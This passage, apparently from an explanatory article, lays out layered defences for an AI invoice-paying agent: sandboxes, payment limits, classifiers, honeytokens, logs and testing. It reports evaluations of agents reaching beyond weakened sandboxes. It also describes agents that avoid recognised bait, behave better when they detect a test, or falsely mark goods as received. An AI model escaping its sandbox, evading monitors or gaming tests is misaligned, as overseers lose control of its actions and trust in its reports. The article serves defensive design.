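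That is encouraging, but there were only two scenarios, and Anthropic had used Siren both to tune the classifier and to test it. An attacker might also look for ways to defeat all three remedies at once.

The wording of the task mattered more than its urgency. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 points. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models when Anthropic cut wording that granted wide control of the machine or asked for an exhaustive search and an account of everything checked. If this carries over to office work, "clear the backlog by Friday" is less dangerous than "you have full control of the accounts system".

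Faisal's article concludes that clear rules do more than any wall. Siren cannot show this, because Anthropic deliberately weakened every sandbox in it. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that the remedies do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws, and that the rates do not measure real-world risk.

### A division of labour

An operator can decide where to put a hard boundary by comparing what it prevents with what it obstructs. Suppose that a share q of some kind of action is harmful. Each harmful action costs H, after any recovery, and blocking a proper one costs v in delay or lost work. Blocking every action of that kind is worthwhile if

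qH > (1 − q)v.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 2% of payments to accounts not on the firm's list are fraudulent, each fraud costs 5,000 euros, and sending a proper payment to a clerk costs 20 euros. The left side is then 100 euros and the right side 19.60, so the firm should block these payments. Suppose also that 0.1% of payments to regular suppliers are wrong and each error costs 2,000 euros. The left side is then 2 euros and the right side about 20, so blocking all of these payments would cost about ten times what it saved.

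Alignment lowers q, and recovery lowers H. A good boundary covers actions for which q or H is high and v is low. Hard boundaries suit irreversible harm because recovery cannot lower H. If a single loss could ruin the firm, the firm should cap that loss even if the cap looks too expensive by this formula, because the formula relies on an average.

The rule must also be easy to state, like a list of approved accounts. When an agent needs broad access, or its task requires judgement, any rule strict enough to stop the harm would also stop most of the work. The operator must then rely mainly on alignment, with a classifier or a person checking the actions that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Microsoft prefers fixed enforcement to a model's judgement, but even its design leaves the hardest decisions to a guard that assesses the evidence.

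Outsiders cannot lower q, because they neither train nor instruct the agent. They can refuse some actions, as the gym should have done, and they can reduce H. An ID lets them identify whom to hold responsible, a record helps them prove what happened, and a reversible payment lets them recover their money. Outsiders should not assume that the operator's boundaries are strict enough to protect them, because the operator may not count their losses when setting those boundaries.

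Work by government bodies supports parts of this division. NIST's guidelines on protecting access tokens and its project on agent identity concern the records and permissions that outsiders need. UK AISI's findings support testing boundaries repeatedly instead of trusting them once they are in place. Neither body's work settles how much an operator should rely on a model's training, which is the harder decision for a firm whose agent needs broad access.

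### The finished invoice agent

The division leads to an eight-layer design for the invoice agent, and the firm tests each layer as if the others had already failed.

| Layer | Failure it covers | What it leaves uncovered | Test with the other layers assumed to have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-aligned model, clear rules and permission to leave invoices unpaid | False delivery records, improper shortcuts | Deception, rare lapses | Remove the limits in a copy of the system with no real money, and count harmful attempts |
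| Sandbox that reaches only the mail server, order database and bank | Data sent to strangers | Misuse of the three permitted connections | Give a tester control of the agent's workspace and see whether a marked file can leave |
| Payment tool with an approved list and limits, and credentials the agent never holds | Unknown accounts, very large losses | Wrong payments to listed suppliers | Replace the agent with a script that requests forbidden payments |
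| Delivery record that only warehouse staff can write | Payment for goods that never came | Services, mistakes by staff | Have the agent's account claim a delivery that did not happen |
| Classifier, and a clerk for unusual payments | Bad payments that no rule describes | Misread consent, tired clerks | Mix known bad payments with ordinary ones |
| Bait credential that no task needs | An agent or intruder searching where it should not | Misuse of proper access | Use the bait and time the response |
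| Supplier IDs | Impostors asking to change bank details | Dishonest suppliers, stolen keys | Present a copied ID without its private key |
| Log, daily review and recovery agreement with the bank | Errors that passed everything else | Losses nobody notices or can reverse | Make a wrong payment to an account the firm owns, and see who notices and how much comes back |

The bait credential, which security teams call a honeytoken, is the only layer in the table that is new to the firm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use is a strong sign of trouble and false positives are rare. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines honeytokens with hooks into the running model to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope. However, an agent that recognises the bait can avoid it, and one that pays a dishonest regular supplier never encounters it.

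The firm has to set its limits according to how quickly the daily review finds a problem. The most it can lose to listed accounts is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices, less whatever the bank recovers. With a limit of 200,000 euros a day and a review that takes two days to find the problem, the firm could lose 400,000 euros before recovery. A firm that could survive a loss of only 50,000 euros would need a limit of 25,000 a day. Reviewing the log every few hours would not be enough by itself, because the agent could make all 40 of its permitted payments in the first hour.

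Some harm gets through the whole design. A consultant can bill for bad advice, a regular supplier can raise its prices a little each month, and warehouse staff can sign for the wrong goods. An attentive agent might question any of these. That is a reason to pay for a better-aligned model even after the firm has set up every boundary in the table.

### Testing the layers

A test of a fixed rule should not depend on an agent's willingness to misbehave, so the firm tests the payment tool with a script in place of the agent. If the script submits a thousand forbidden payments and the tool refuses them all, the firm has evidence that the tool enforces the rule. It could not get this evidence by watching an honest agent, which would not submit forbidden payments.

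The tester should also look for other ways to produce the same result. Among other things, Microsoft's engineers ask in their reviews whether the agent can achieve a forbidden effect through another tool, and they recently found a case in which it could. For instance, the invoice agent's payment tool may block payments to an unlisted account, while the order database lets the agent edit a listed supplier's bank details. The engineers also ask whether an action reliably goes to a person when evidence is missing or out of date. The firm can check this by disconnecting the warehouse record and seeing whether payments stop.

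Checks that rely on judgment need more test cases, because they can be right many times and still miss the next error. If a clerk catches all of 60 planted bad payments, we can be 95% confident that the clerk's miss rate is below 5%. At two planted payments a day, the test takes 30 working days. Some of those payments should arrive at the end of a long afternoon.

The agent is the hardest layer to test because it may recognise an artificial case and behave better than usual. Copies of the firm's own past invoices, with a few details changed, are probably more convincing than invented ones. The firm should include a backlog that the agent cannot finish, to see whether it reports this or starts marking missing goods as received.

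Testing each layer separately cannot reveal failures that the layers share, so the firm also needs to test them together, using the cases most likely to defeat several layers at once, such as expert forgeries. If the combined system lets through many more of these cases than the separate results predict, the layers share a weakness, and the firm should look for a different kind of protection before adding more of the same kind.

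The test results go out of date whenever part of the system changes. A new model may find routes that the old one missed, and a software supplier may alter a tool the firm has already approved. Microsoft found that an outside tool could quietly expand its functions after approval, and that the protocol connecting it to the agent could not detect the change. The firm should rerun the relevant tests after each update and keep payment limits low until it has the results.
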